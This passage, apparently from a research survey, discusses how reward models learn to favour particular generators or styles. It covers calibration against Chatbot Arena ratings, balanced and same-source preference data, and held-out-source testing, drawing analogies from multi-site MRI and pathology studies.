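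*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) describes a smaller change, which fixes less than 2% of a reward model's neurons, each at its median value. These are the neurons whose activity correlates most with length, paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold type or words repeated from the prompt. Accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard part rose from 45.7% to 47.6% for one reward model and fell from 49.8% to 49.0% for another.

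A method that corrects only for length had a much larger effect on the second model, raising Hard accuracy to 80.1% but lowering Easy accuracy from 88.4% to 59.6%. The model went from giving richly styled responses higher scores to giving them lower ones. The intervention by Shinoda and colleagues avoids this reversal but leaves most of the original bias in place.

### Calibrating scores with human votes

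In *CHARM*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2025) scored responses from many language models with five reward models. They compared the average scores with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The scores and ratings mostly agreed, but some language models received much higher scores than their ratings justified. The clearest case was Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small model that its developers had tuned on preference data.

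Arena ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which the difference between two ratings gives an expected win rate. For an overrated generator $O$ and a reference generator $R$,

$$P(O) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(\text{Elo}_R - \text{Elo}_O)/400}}$$

The Gemma model is rated 1216 and GPT-4o mini 1273, so people should prefer the Gemma model 42% of the time. The mismatch Zhu and colleagues report for a Skywork reward model implies that the reward model's figure was about 79%.

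To correct this, they had both generators respond to 20,000 prompts and looked for a constant $\Delta$ that minimises

$$\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma\big(s_i^O + \Delta - s_i^R\big) - P(O)\Big)^2$$

where $s_i^O$ and $s_i^R$ are the reward model's scores for the two responses to prompt $i$. If the score gap were the same for every prompt, $\Delta$ would be about −1.65, and because the gaps vary it has to be larger. This constant is an estimate of the source bonus that the generator enjoyed. The researchers then labelled each pair by the corrected scores and trained the reward model further on the new labels. The finished model needs no offset and does not have to know which generator wrote a response.

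| Skywork reward model | Mismatch with arena ratings | RM-Bench, chat | RM-Bench, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.639 | 68.7% | 69.9% |
| Trained further on its own uncorrected labels | | 68.9% | 70.0% |
| Trained further on CHARM's labels | 0.03 | 73.9% | 71.5% |
| Trained further on 55,000 arena votes | 0.459 | 56.9% | 60.4% |

The mismatch is the gap between the reward model's win rate and the expected one, divided by the expected win rate of the stronger generator. The second row shows that extra training alone did not help this model. Training on individual arena votes did much worse than using the ratings. Zhu and colleagues point out that such collections contain few comparisons involving the overrated generator, which may be why.

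The benefit was smaller for the other four reward models. Training on CHARM's labels instead of uncorrected ones raised overall RM-Bench accuracy by at most 0.9 points and made no difference for one model. The model with the smallest initial mismatch ended slightly below its original score.

The researchers also looked at two generators they had not used for the calibration, Qwen2-72B-Instruct and Mistral Large. The corrected Skywork model's win rates for these were also closer to the arena's. Both generators may have contributed to the model's original training data, so this is not a true held-out source test, but it does suggest that the correction works for more than one pair of generators.

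A likely reason is that generators have stylistic habits in common. In the Skywork model's uncorrected labels, emojis occurred 2.38 times as often in chosen responses as in rejected ones. In the corrected labels the ratio was 0.61, so the correction reversed the preference for emojis instead of removing it. Responses from a generator that uses emojis well could now be rejected for them. Using one offset for all prompts is also crude, since the mismatch ranged from 0.32 for mathematics and reasoning to 0.89 for factual questions. Using separate offsets for six kinds of prompt raised overall RM-Bench accuracy from 71.4% to 72.3%.

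CHARM needs arena ratings for the generators it calibrates, and many research models have none. It also treats the arena voters' judgement as correct, so if they like a generator for its style, that preference stays in the reward model. Small changes in the ratings matter less. When newer ratings raised the Gemma model's expected win rate to about 45%, the corrected reward model's overall accuracy stayed almost the same (71.4%).

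CHARM therefore adjusts the source prior to match people's votes rather than eliminating it, so even people who regard source as evidence of quality can accept the method. This may also explain why accuracy did not fall with CHARM but did in the emotion study, where the penalty pushed the content head's correlation with generators' records towards zero.

None of these studies reports how accurately a corrected reward model scores responses from a generator absent from its training data. A blank in the table means the studies give no result.

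| Method | Bias tested | Accuracy before and after | Result on unseen generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN, original version | Length | | |
| ODIN with a generator head (Yang and colleagues) | Generator's record and length | 61.3 to 50.5 (weighted F1, text only) | |
| RRM | Length and an added opening phrase | 80.6% to 84.2% (RewardBench) | |
| Rewritten pairs (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | Length, lists, jargon, flattery, vagueness | About the same (RewardBench) | |
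| Reweighting, 3 targets (Wang and colleagues) | Length and formatting | 77.4% to 76.0% (RewardBench 2) | |
| Null-space projection (Fein and colleagues) | Length, uncertainty, position, agreement with the user | 70.1% to 69.3% (RewardBench 2, without the agreement correction) | |
| Fixing neurons (Shinoda and colleagues) | Length, paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold type, repeated words | 89.0% to 89.1% and 86.7% to 86.8% (RewardBench, two models) | |
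| CHARM, Skywork model | Overrating of one generator | 69.9% to 71.5% (RM-Bench) | Win rates closer to the arena's for two generators not used in calibration |

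## The case for balancing sources when data are collected

The corrections in the previous section all start from biased data, so developers have to guess how much of a generator's advantage is style and how much is quality. They could avoid the guess by collecting data in which source does not predict the label. Recognising a generator would then not help a reward model predict the label, whichever features identify that generator.

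Suppose A and B each win half of their comparisons. A reward model that scores responses only by source has an average loss of 0.69 if it gives both the same score. Giving A a lead of 1.39 points, the best choice when A won 80% of the time, raises the loss to 0.92, so training pushes the lead back towards zero.

Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, tested this idea with shop names. They used DPO to train three language models to choose the product that better met a customer's request. Each of the 5,000 training pairs contained products from two shops, and the researchers varied how often one shop had the better product. They then had the models choose between equally good products. They ran the experiment with three pairs of invented shops, such as Kelto and Varnis, and with Amazon against three real competitors.

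| How often the shop had the better product in training | Invented shop chosen | Amazon chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | About 50% | 53.7–62.7% |
| 50% | 49.4–51.0% | 49.7–51.9% |
| 80% | 70.1–75.1% | 78.0–82.5% |
| 20% | 24.5–28.5% | 17.7–25.3% |

Balanced training created no preference for the invented shops and removed most of the existing preference for Amazon. But balance is harder to achieve across generators than across shops. The researchers could attach a shop name to any product, whereas a generator's style affects the whole response and often comes with real differences in quality.

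### Same-source pairs

The simplest design uses one generator for both responses. For example, a developer can have A solve a mathematics problem several times and pair a correct solution with an incorrect one. A's characteristic patterns appear in both responses, so any bonus for A cancels out.

If A solves the problem with probability $p$, two attempts give one correct and one incorrect solution with probability $2p(1-p)$. This is 50% when $p$ is 0.5, 18% when it is 0.9 and 2% when it is 0.99, so a strong generator yields few usable pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that similar responses can also make human labels noisy and expensive.

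Same-source pairs cannot correct a bias that the reward model already has, because the bonus cancels and the loss does not penalise it. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour the writing of the language model they started from. The loss on balanced cross-source pairs does penalise this bias, as the Amazon result suggests.

### Balanced cross-source pairs

Yang and colleagues recommend that future emotion datasets keep comparisons between generators but balance the winners within each pair, though they did not test this.

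In the worked example, A won 720 of its 900 comparisons with B. A developer could keep all 180 of B's wins and a random 180 of A's. This would reduce a source-only predictor's accuracy to 50% but discard 60% of the pairs. If the favourite wins a share $w$ of the comparisons, this method keeps a share $2(1-w)$. It would keep at most about 1,100 of EmoPrefer-V2's 1,625 pairs and none of Dolci Think DPO's, where the favourite always won.

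Developers need to balance each generator's wins within each subject as well as overall. If generator A wins 80% of the comparisons in mathematics and generator B wins 80% in programming, a model could pick the winner 80% of the time from the subject and generator alone, even if overall wins are balanced.

Discarding pairs according to their labels can also create the opposite bias. Suppose A usually wins because its answers are better, but wins only half of the pairs in which both answers are equally good. If the developer drops three quarters of A's wins, B wins 80% of the equally good pairs that remain. A reward model that scores quality accurately can then lower its loss by subtracting 1.39 points from the scores of A's answers.

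Developers can avoid this confounding by selecting pairs by quality instead of by label. For questions with known answers, they could include equal numbers of pairs where only source A is right and where only source B is right. If correctness decides the label, knowing the source doesn't help predict it.

Using more generators is easier than balancing them, but it helps less. Curci and colleagues sorted nine generators into three tiers by benchmark scores and always labelled the higher tier's response as preferred. Source still determined the label, but the preferred responses no longer shared one style. The average benchmark gain from DPO was 1.45 points for Qwen2 1.5B, up from 0.55 when training on single generator pairs, and 2.00 points for Gemma 2 2B, up from 0.82. The gain did not increase for Mistral 7B, and the gains remained well below those from the original dataset, which used many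 generators and an AI judge.

### Controlled edits

A developer can also create a preference pair by changing one property of a single output. For example, changing a number in the last step of a correct solution produces a pair that differs only in correctness, and the original should be preferred.

Li and colleagues built IsoVRBench this way, using eight kinds of edit to generated videos. Five keep the same generator on both sides:

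- reordering segments of the video
- holding frames so that the motion stutters
- regenerating the motion between fixed frames
- changing one detail of the prompt
- using 8 steps instead of 50 to turn random noise into a video.

The other three replace the video with one from a weaker generator. The original is always labeled as better, so the pairs need no human labels. People who checked 45 pairs of each kind agreed with the intended label 84% to 100% of the time.

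The researchers also checked whether regenerating the motion had changed the picture quality. Raters compared one frame from each version and judged the two equal in 41 of 45 pairs.

Li and colleagues then trained a reward model, IsoVRM-Q2, on 160,000 constructed pairs. VideoReward started from the same base model but was trained on a larger set of human preferences. A third model, IsoVRM-VR, is VideoReward with further training on the constructed pairs. The table shows each model's agreement with human preferences, and the blank means the study gives no result.

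| Benchmark | VideoReward | IsoVRM-Q2 | IsoVRM-Q2 without weaker-generator pairs | IsoVRM-VR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VBench-2.0 | 56.3% | 60.1% | | 63.5% |
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 73.2% | 71.5% | 69.6% | 73.3% |
| GenAI-Bench | 69.9% | 67.9% | 66.3% | 68.2% |
| MJ-Bench-Video | 66.4% | 61.2% | 60.7% | 69.0% |

The VBench-2.0 scores here cover 11,029 comparisons, while VideoReward's earlier figure of 50.6% came from a subset of 2,494. IsoVRM-Q2 beat VideoReward by 3.8 points on this benchmark, which includes two generators that were not in VideoReward's training data, but trailed it on the other three benchmarks.

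The full training set was not balanced by source. The stronger generator won all 60,000 pairs in which the generators differed, so a source-only predictor would be right on about 69% of all 160,000 pairs. The version trained without those 60,000 pairs is a better test of balancing. It lost only 0.5 to 1.9 points, and part of that loss may come from having less training data. Source predicts most of the labels on VideoGen-RewardBench and GenAI-Bench, so a model that relies less on source may lose points there without judging videos any worse. But without a VBench-2.0 score for this version, it is unclear whether the 3.8-point advantage would remain.

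IsoVRM-VR's higher VBench-2.0 score may come partly from separating strong generators from weak ones more sharply. By its scores, Kling won 81.2% of its comparisons and CogVideo won 9.7%. By human judgments, they won 64.6% and 28.1%. Across the four generators, IsoVRM-VR's win rates differed from the human ones by 12.0 percentage points on average, compared with 9.9 for VideoReward.

Constructed pairs can also introduce a new shortcut, because the altered video always loses. On new prompts, both IsoVRM models were at least 99% accurate on six of the eight kinds of edit. They may have learned to detect traces of the editing, which would not help with ordinary videos. Their much lower agreement with human preferences is consistent with this, although those preferences are also noisier.

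### Video generators trained on these rewards

Li and colleagues used each of the three reward models to train a copy of the same video generator. People compared the generators' videos for 80 prompts in three rounds of annotation. The IsoVRM-Q2 generator won 56.2% of comparisons with the VideoReward generator, and the IsoVRM-VR generator won 57.1% of comparisons with it. The IsoVRM-Q2 generator won 54.6% of comparisons with the IsoVRM-VR generator.

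On average, two rounds agreed on only 59.4% of the comparisons, while coin tosses would agree on 50%. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.18. The raters were probably not guessing, because within a round they rarely preferred video A to B, B to C and C to A. They seem to have had different tastes. The results are encouraging evidence for constructed pairs, but with only 80 prompts, margins this small could partly be chance.

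### Scanning the same people on several machines

Zech and colleagues equalised pneumonia rates between two hospitals, but the hospitals still had different patients. In a travelling-subject study, every hospital scans the same people, so consistent differences between hospitals come from the machines and procedures.

For *Harmonization of resting-state functional MRI data across multiple imaging sites* (2019), Yamashita, Yahata and colleagues sent nine healthy men to 12 sites for 411 scanning sessions. They combined these scans with data from patients and healthy people whom the sites had recruited. They wanted to separate measurement bias, which comes from the machines, from sampling bias, which comes from differences between the people each site recruits.

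They measured how closely the activity of pairs of brain regions rises and falls together. In simplified form, their model for each connection is

$$\text{ordinary participants:}\quad c = \mu + m_k + s_k + d + \varepsilon$$

$$\text{travelling subjects:}\quad c = \mu + m_k + p_j + \varepsilon$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $m_k$ is the measurement bias of site $k$, $s_k$ is its sampling bias, $d$ is the effect of a disorder, $p_j$ is the usual deviation of traveller $j$ and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Ordinary data give only the sum of $m_k$ and $s_k$. Suppose a brain region appears 0.30 mm thicker at hospital B than elsewhere in ordinary participants, but only 0.20 mm thicker in travellers. The machine accounts for 0.20 mm, and the remaining 0.10 mm is a real difference between people.

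The typical measurement bias was 0.041, larger than the typical effect of schizophrenia (0.038), depression (0.033) or autism (0.030). Subtracting the bias estimated from the travellers' scans reduced measurement bias by 29%, compared with 3% for ComBat. This comparison favoured the new method, because the researchers measured the remaining bias with other scans of the same nine men. On independent data, the travelling-subject method improved schizophrenia detection, depression detection and age prediction. ComBat was the best method for depression and age, but it made schizophrenia detection worse than it was without correction.

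Newer datasets also show how much repeat scans of one person vary on the same machine. For *A multi-site, multi-modal travelling-heads resource for brain MRI harmonisation*, Warrington, Torchi and colleagues (2025) scanned 20 people on six machines each and rescanned nine of them five more times on a single machine. For some measurements, one person's results varied as much between machines as different people's results did on one machine. ComBat reduced the variation between machines, but not to the level of repeat scans on the same machine.

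*TRAMFIX*, a travelling-subject dataset from Melbourne, had highly consistent results across scanners with the same manufacturer and settings. *Easy-to-use and easy-to-interpret quality control* describes a dataset that covers far more scanners, with scans of one man on 116 scanners at 96 sites. Because it has only one subject, the dataset cannot show whether a scanner affects everyone in the same way.

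Yamashita and colleagues acknowledge that sending many people to every site is slow and expensive. The method also does not help with a hospital that no traveller has visited. *Generalizable brain network markers of major depressive disorder across multiple imaging sites* used the travelling-subject method for its original data but ComBat for its independent validation data.

### One answer in several styles

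For text, the equivalent of scanning one traveller on several scanners could be rewriting one answer in several generators' styles. A developer would take a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question and rewrite each in the styles of A and B. Pairing each correct version with each incorrect one gives four pairs, in which each style is preferred and rejected equally often. Two versions of the same answer should get the same score, so any difference would measure the reward model's style bonus.

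Researchers have already used parts of this design to study AI judges. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a model answered a question in its own words, and GPT-4.1 then wrote two given answers in the style of that response. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) reports that self-preference fell, but did not disappear, when DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both models' answers in a common style.

A rewrite may not reproduce the intended style. In *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that summaries rewritten with their method passed for the intended model's work 60.8% of the time, compared with 33.1% for the best earlier method. A rewrite can also keep traces of the original generator, as did the paraphrases that Sun and colleagues tested.

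Rewriting can also change things that should stay the same. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, observed that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typing errors when it rewrites a text, whatever it was asked to change. Comparing the original with the rewrite would then measure the effect of the corrections too. Their solution is to rewrite twice. For an answer $y$ that A wrote to prompt $x$, this would estimate the effect of A's style as

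$$r\big(x,\operatorname{Re}(\operatorname{Re}(y,B),A)\big) - r\big(x,\operatorname{Re}(y,B)\big)$$

where $\operatorname{Re}(y,B)$ is the answer rewritten in B's style and $r$ is the reward. Both texts have been through the rewriter, so the corrections cancel. The estimate is reliable if the rewriter makes the same incidental changes in both directions and those changes affect the reward independently of style. Using A itself as the rewriter could violate the first condition, because A may imitate its own style better than B's.

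### Variety and other confounders

Using a single source limits what a dataset covers. In an analysis of only six sites, Yamashita and colleagues found that the sites seemed to recruit from different subpopulations, so scanning more people at a few sites would not represent the whole population. The same concern applies to preference data, because a dataset from one generator contains few examples of mistakes that only other generators make.

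Balancing sources also leaves other associations in place. Community Alignment has only one generator, yet reward models trained on it apparently learned an artefact of recruitment. Longer responses could keep winning even when the generators win equally often, so Yang and colleagues also recommend strictly controlling length.

Each additional variable divides the data further. The seven generators in EmoPrefer-V2 form 21 possible pairings. Dividing each pairing by five subjects and three ranges of length would create 315 groups in which to balance winners, with an average of only about five pairs in each.

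## The case for testing separately by source

Developers who cannot balance their data can check whether a model depends on source by measuring its accuracy separately for different combinations of generators. Supporters argue that nobody should trust a correction without such a test. Making the source harder to detect does not guarantee better judgement, as the CORAL result on tumour images showed.

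The test is also useful when developers remove nothing. Training a policy and comparing finished systems require different abilities, and a single accuracy figure that combines them may not describe either one.

### Which scores to report

The first score to report should be a source-only predictor's, because it shows how well a model could score without using the content. Yang and colleagues calculated each generator's source prior from four fifths of their emotion data and used it to predict the labels in the remaining fifth, so no pair's label was used in its own prediction. If a reward model scores no higher than this predictor, its score is not evidence that it judges content.

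Next come the scores for each pair of generators. Let $a_{gh}$ be the model's accuracy on pairs in which $g$'s response beat $h$'s, and $a_{hg}$ its accuracy on pairs in which $h$'s response won. Two numbers summarise them:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{a_{gh} + a_{hg}}{2}, \qquad \text{lean towards } g = a_{gh} - a_{hg}$$

A predictor that always picks $g$ has a balanced accuracy of 50% and a lean of 100 points, however often $g$ wins. The content reader in the two-generator example has a balanced accuracy of 70% and no lean. The text-only emotion judge was right in roughly 90% of the pairs that the favourite won and 20% of the pairs that the favourite lost. Its balanced accuracy over all generators was therefore about 55%, although its overall score was 66.5.

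Same-source pairs need a separate score, $a_{gg}$. A source-only predictor gets 50% on them, so anything higher must come from the responses themselves. This score can be computed only if the dataset contains such pairs. PRISM does, which let Verhoeven and colleagues see that reward models did worse when the same generator had written both responses.

Results on counter-prior pairs are easy to misread because the pairs are selected by their labels. A source-only predictor scores zero on them by construction, so that score is not a finding. The group also contains a disproportionate share of annotators' mistakes. Suppose A's response is really better in 80% of its comparisons with B, and annotators pick the wrong response 10% of the time. B is then labeled the winner in 26% of the comparisons (18% correctly and 8% by mistake), so 31% of the counter-prior labels are wrong. A perfect judge of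 quality would agree with 97% of the labels when A won but only 69% when B won, so it would appear to favor A by 28 points even though it ignores the source.

The two responses in a counter-prior pair may also be closer in quality than those in other pairs, which would make them harder for any judge to rank. Accuracy well below 50% on these pairs is a stronger warning, because random guessing would do better. Yang and colleagues recommend having several annotators label each pair, which would reduce labeling mistakes. When answers can be checked, developers can avoid the problem by grouping pairs by which generator was correct instead of which one an annotator preferred.

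### How many pairs a group needs

If a model's accuracy on a group of $n$ independent pairs is $a$, the 95% confidence interval extends about $h$ on either side, where

$$h = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n = \frac{1.96^2\,a(1-a)}{h^2}$$

For an accuracy of 70% and a margin of 5 points, $n$ is $3.84 \times 0.21 / 0.0025$, or about 323 pairs. A margin of 10 points needs about 81. The formula agrees with the intervals Yang and colleagues obtained by resampling their data. For the text-only judge on their 310 pairs of similar length, resampling gave a margin of 5.4 points, and the formula gives 5.3.

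EmoPrefer-V2 has 1,625 usable pairs across 21 pairings of generators, or about 77 per pairing, which gives each pairing a margin of error of about 10 points. The counter-prior pairs average only 26 per pairing, with a margin of almost 18 points. A dataset of this size can therefore reveal a strong overall lean, but it can't reliably show which generators the judge favours.

Pairs that share a prompt or an annotator contain less information than the same number of independent pairs, so the formula is too optimistic for them. Researchers can correct for this by resampling whole prompts or annotators. They should also expect some false alarms, because with 21 pairings, about one of the 95% intervals will miss the true accuracy by chance.

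### Leaving whole generators out of training

The scores so far could all come from pairs whose generators the model saw in training. A held-out source test trains the model on every pair that doesn't involve generator $h$, then tests it on the pairs that do. Domain-generalization benchmarks do the same with hospitals.

A low score may only mean that $h$'s responses are hard to judge. To separate difficulty from unfamiliarity, a developer can train a second model on the same number of pairs, including some with $h$, and test both on the same new pairs:

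$$\text{cost of unfamiliarity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{trained with } h} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{trained without } h}$$

Leaving out one of EmoPrefer-V2's seven generators would remove two sevenths of the pairs on average. That is about 464 pairs for testing, enough for a margin of error of 4 points at 70% accuracy.

Those pairs would still contain one familiar generator each, so the shortcut would remain. A model could pick or reject the familiar response according to whether its generator usually wins. Only pairs between two unseen generators prevent this, and holding out any two generators would leave about 77 such pairs. Developers should also leave out close relatives of the test generator, since models from the same family write alike.

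### Tumour slides from hundreds of hospitals

Pathology has a well-documented example of what such a split can reveal. The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA) is a public collection of more than 20,000 digital slides, with tissue from hundreds of sites. Many researchers have trained models on TCGA slides and tested them on other slides from the same sites. *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) examined this practice for six types of cancer and more than 3,000 patients.

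A network could identify which site had submitted a slide, with an average AUC of 0.964 to 0.998 depending on the cancer. A network given the patients' clinical characteristics instead of the slides averaged 0.623, so differences in the recorded characteristics explain little of the first network's performance. After the researchers standardised the slides' colours, the average AUC for identifying the site was still above 0.85.

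The researchers then trained networks to predict 58 features of patients and tumours, using cross-validation. This method divides the data into parts, then uses each part to test a model trained on the others. Ordinarily each site has patients in every part. Preserved-site cross-validation puts all of a site's patients in the same part, so no model is tested on a site it trained on.

Keeping sites whole can leave one part with most of the patients who have the feature. Howard and colleagues therefore let an optimisation program assign the sites. In symbols, the aim is to minimise

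$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{s} x_{sk}\,n_{sc} - \frac{N_c}{K}\Big)^2$$

where $x_{sk}$ is 1 if site $s$ goes into part $k$ and 0 otherwise, $n_{sc}$ is the number of patients at site $s$ with outcome $c$, $N_c$ is the total with that outcome, and $K$ is the number of parts. The parts matched those of ordinary cross-validation perfectly for 32 of the 58 features. Seven features, all in bowel cancer, had substantial imbalances.

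Keeping each site's data in a single fold lowered the AUC by 0.069 on average. The networks could no longer predict 20 of the 56 features they had been able to predict under ordinary cross-validation.

| Feature | Ordinary cross-validation | Preserved-site cross-validation |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry, breast cancer | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Genetic ancestry, bowel cancer | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| ALK gene fusion, lung adenocarcinoma | 0.637 | 0.417 |
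| Mucinous tumour type, bowel cancer | 0.788 | 0.712 |

Performance fell little or not at all for most features that pathologists can see under a microscope, such as tumour grade. One would expect this pattern if the networks had used the site mainly where the tissue provided little other information. However, some of the genetic changes were rare, so chance may explain part of the decline for those.

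Howard and colleagues also ran what amounts to a counter-prior test. The University of Chicago was the only breast cancer site where most patients had African ancestry. Networks trained on other Chicago slides misclassified Chicago patients of European ancestry as having African ancestry more often than networks trained without Chicago slides. The comparison included only three patients of European ancestry.

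Keeping each site whole when splitting the data also gives a better measure of colour standardisation than site detection does. Under this split, 17.5% of predictable features became undetectable with one standard method, compared with 35.7% without it. Sites were still easy to identify after standardisation, but the networks seem to have relied on site less.

### Hip fractures matched for everything but the fracture

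Leaving out a hospital does not help when the sources are scanners and departments within one health system. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) used matching instead. The dataset was 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, 3% of which showed a fracture. Models given only the image identified the scanner model almost perfectly (AUC 1.00) and predicted with some success whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority (0.79).

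The researchers' X-ray model for detecting fractures had an AUC of 0.78. A model that used only hospital variables, such as the scanner and the order's priority, reached 0.89. To find out what the X-ray model was using, the researchers kept the fracture images in the test set and paired each with the most similar image without a fracture. They varied the criteria for similarity.

| What the images without fractures had to match | AUC |
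|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| All of these and the hospital variables | 0.52 |

With full matching, the model did no better than chance (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). Matching on age and sex alone would not have revealed the problem.

To check whether matching simply makes every test harder, Badgeley and colleagues applied the same procedure to a hip-fracture model that William Gale and colleagues had trained on emergency patients in Australia. Its AUC was 0.99 with both random choice and full matching. This test was less strict because the Australian records contained fewer variables to match on, but it shows that a good model can pass.

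The study also found that hidden shortcuts do harm when people combine a model's output with other evidence. The researchers simulated a doctor who treats the image score and the patient's details as independent evidence. This approach had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together, because the image score already reflected some of the patient's details. A developer would make the same mistake by adding generators' win rates to the scores of a reward model that has already learned them.

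### Testing again at every hospital

A model that passes at one new hospital may still fail at the next. In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, a 2023 commentary, Alexey Youssef and colleagues argue that researchers often choose outside datasets because they are available, not because they resemble the places that will use the model. They propose repeated local tests instead, starting before a hospital uses the model. The hospital can first test the model on past records, then run it in "silent mode", recording its predictions without letting them affect care and comparing them with what happened to the patients.

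Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, give the underlying reasons: patients and measurement procedures differ between places, and both change over time. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, also argue for local evaluation. But local tests show less than outside ones about whether a model will work under other conditions. A model that relies on a hospital's scanner can pass every local test until the hospital replaces the scanner, so local tests need to be repeated.

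Hospitals vary in whether and how they test the AI models they use. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports a 2023 survey of more than 2,400 US hospitals, 65% of which used AI or predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked the models' accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias. Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* describes a survey of 25 health-system executives, 92% of whom said their organisations evaluated outside AI tools before use, though the methods ranged from formal test cases to limited pilots. *From bedside to bench*, a 2026 review, still calls external validation relatively rare in research on predictive models.

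For reward models, the equivalent is to repeat the test whenever a new generator appears. New responses are much easier to collect than data on new patients.

### Benchmarks with one generator on both sides

Some reward-model benchmarks already include same-source pairs. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. The first of its two halves tests whether a reward model prefers a correct response to an incorrect one when the same language model wrote both. They took 2,555 prompts with checkable answers from five existing tests of knowledge, mathematics, science, programming and instruction following. For each prompt, they sampled 32 responses from one of four models and checked them automatically. They generally dropped prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were correct.

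The other half consists of 16,038 human votes between responses from 20 different models, so its pairs are cross-source. *Preference Proxy Evaluations* (Frick, Li and colleagues) reports scores on the harder prompts in this half, including those of a simple length baseline.

| Predictor | Human votes, different generators (hard prompts) | Correct against incorrect, same generator |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 69% |
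| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 61% |
| Length baseline | 59.8% | 46% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 61% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 64% |

The length baseline beats two reward models on the human votes but does worse than chance on the same-source pairs. The two halves also differ in what the label measures, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of source. Neither half includes a score for a source-only predictor.

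The researchers also checked which scores predict a reward model's usefulness. They used nine reward models to label responses from Llama 3.1 8B, trained a copy of it on each set of labels, and collected 12,190 human votes on the results. How well a reward model ranked the 20 generators had almost no correlation with how much people liked the model trained on its labels. This fits the argument that generators' records don't help when one policy writes every response. Accuracy on individual human votes was the best predictor, with a correlation of about 0.8 when the researchers gave most weight to each reward model's weakest categories of prompt. This result supports reporting the worst group as well as the average, although it comes from only nine reward models.

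The result only partly supports same-source tests, because accuracy on the cross-source votes predicted success better than accuracy on the checkable pairs did. Success was also measured by human votes, so a reward model that favored the same styles as the voters would have had an advantage on both the cross-source votes and the measure of success. When the researchers adjusted the final votes for style, the correlations with the cross-source half fell slightly and those with the same-source half did not change.

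In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) object to benchmarks that pair a strong model's response with a weak model's, because a reward model can pass by recognising the strong model's style. They had GPT-4o write both responses for most of their 1,327 prompts. For mathematics and programming, they sampled several answers and kept one correct and one incorrect. For general questions, GPT-4o inserted a factual error into a correct answer, and people checked the results. GPT-4o then rewrote every answer to produce the benchmark's three styles.

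Each prompt gives nine comparisons. In three the answers have matching styles (Normal), in three the correct answer has the richer style (Easy), and in three the incorrect answer has the richer style (Hard). The model with the best average, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard. Its Hard accuracy was only 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in programming, so in those domains it usually rated a wrong answer in a richer style above a correct one in a plainer style.

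One part of RM-Bench has the flaw that the paper criticises. For 284 harmful requests, GPT-4o wrote the refusals, which are the correct choices, and an uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful answers. Source therefore predicts the label perfectly in the original versions of these pairs. Harmful content is probably easy to recognise without this cue, but the high safety scores (95.7% for the same Skywork model) are weaker evidence of judgement than the other scores.

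Developers could use the same grid for generators by replacing the style of each correct and incorrect answer with its source. The diagonal would contain same-source pairs, and the off-diagonal cells would show whether a reward model still scores the correct answer higher when it comes from the source that usually loses. Because correctness would determine the labels, annotators' mistakes would not concentrate in the counter-prior cells.

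### Adjusting a ranking for style

Chatbot Arena handles style after the votes are in. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe a method called style control, which the site introduced in August 2024. It adds style to the Bradley–Terry model behind the ranking:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma^{\top} z\big)$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two generators, $z$ lists the differences in style between their answers, and $\gamma$ is the estimated effect of each difference on the vote. The first version covered length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. The length difference is relative:

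$$z_{\text{length}} = \frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}$$

The site divides the difference in length between two answers by their combined length, so answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. It then standardises these values. When the site controlled for style, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length had by far the largest effect of the style features.

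Because each generator has its own strength in the equation, the method estimates the effect of length mainly from how votes between the same generators change as their answers get longer or shorter. It assumes that this effect is the same for every prompt and generator, that the listed features cover the style that matters, and that longer answers are not better for some unmeasured reason. The method's creators note that the last assumption can fail, since working through a problem step by step can make an answer both longer and more accurate. The adjustment would then take away credit that the generator had earned.

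Later versions add more terms. Arena's *Sentiment Control* extends the method to the emotional tone of answers and acknowledges the same weakness. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time.

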